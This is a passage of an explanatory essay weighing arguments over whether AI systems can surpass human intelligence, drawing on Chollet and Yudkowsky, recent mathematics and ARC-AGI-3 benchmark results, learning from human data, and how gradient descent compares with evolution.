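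Chollet's point about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but could experiment only on computers, they might make progress 50 times faster. By the formula for waiting time, his guess implies that they now spend only about 2% of their time waiting for results. If they spend 20%, they would make progress only five times faster. Nobody knows which figure is closer. But bottlenecks limit how quickly a better mind can improve the world or itself, not how good a mind can be.

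Chollet also thinks that civilisation, rather than any individual, does the important thinking. Yudkowsky offers a chess game as a counterexample. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who agreed on their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. The result shows that adding people is sometimes a poor substitute for a better mind, though it was a single game, and chess is hard to divide into parts that different people can work on.

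### What machines have done so far

The clearest results are in mathematics. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult, research-level problems. That score leaves the test almost no room to measure further progress.

A new proof is stronger evidence of ability than a high score on existing problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that every network that stays connected when any one link is cut contains a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s.

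Yet GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% on a setup that also preserves its earlier reasoning. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing models, because every model can use the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the other setup even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its best on the standard one. This suggests that Astra was held back mostly by losing track of its own work. People keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the 99.9% may be a better guide to how Astra compares with a person.

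When a machine beats the best people at a task, human performance can't be the ceiling for that task. General ability could still have a ceiling near the human level, since computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since the 1950s and nobody took that to mean they were smarter overall. The case against a general ceiling gets stronger as the tasks become more varied, and unsolved mathematics is much closer to what people mean by reasoning than long division is. It would be stronger still if one system also surpassed people at long projects, but in the summer of 2026 the best systems completed only about a fifth of the long computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. These results don't bear on whether brains made of neurons have a ceiling, because the machines run on chips.

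### Will learning from people hold machines back?

Most of these systems begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. This training does not directly reward better answers than the writers would have given, so the systems might stall near the writers' level. Chollet argues on the podcast Mindscape that language models will never be truly intelligent, though other kinds of AI might be.

Imitating many people can still produce better answers than any one of them would give. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a system that learned only the most common answer would be more accurate than any of them. This works less well when people share a misconception.

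Machines can also learn without human examples if they can check their own results. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from records of human games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, and within three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person. Software can check many proofs too, and a machine that proves an open conjecture can't have copied the proof from people. The objection is therefore strongest for work that nobody can check quickly, such as deciding which research question matters.

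### Gradient descent as a local search

Engineers train AI systems by gradient descent, which resembles evolution in one important way. A system contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each step, training changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the system's errors:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

Training a machine through small changes that help immediately could, like natural selection, stop at a local optimum. A machine that stalled at the human level would therefore be no better evidence of a hard ceiling than a brain that stalled there.

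Gradient descent is less likely than evolution to get stuck. If a system could change in 100 independent directions, each equally likely to help or harm, the chance that every one would make things worse is about one in 10³⁰, and real systems have billions of directions. This calculation is crude because the directions aren't independent, and a system that has already improved a lot is not at a random point. Gradient descent also gets a separate signal for each weight, while selection acts on whole animals and chance often obscures the result.

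Engineers can escape a local optimum in ways that evolution can't. Freely rotating wheels are rare in living things because half a wheel is useless, but people can build a whole wheel from a drawing. They can also redesign an AI system and train it from scratch, even if several intermediate versions perform badly. Because training a large system is expensive, however, they usually prefer to modify what already works, so the whole industry could settle on a design that is good but far from the best.

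Some obstacles also lie outside a model's weights. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without retraining the model, by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.
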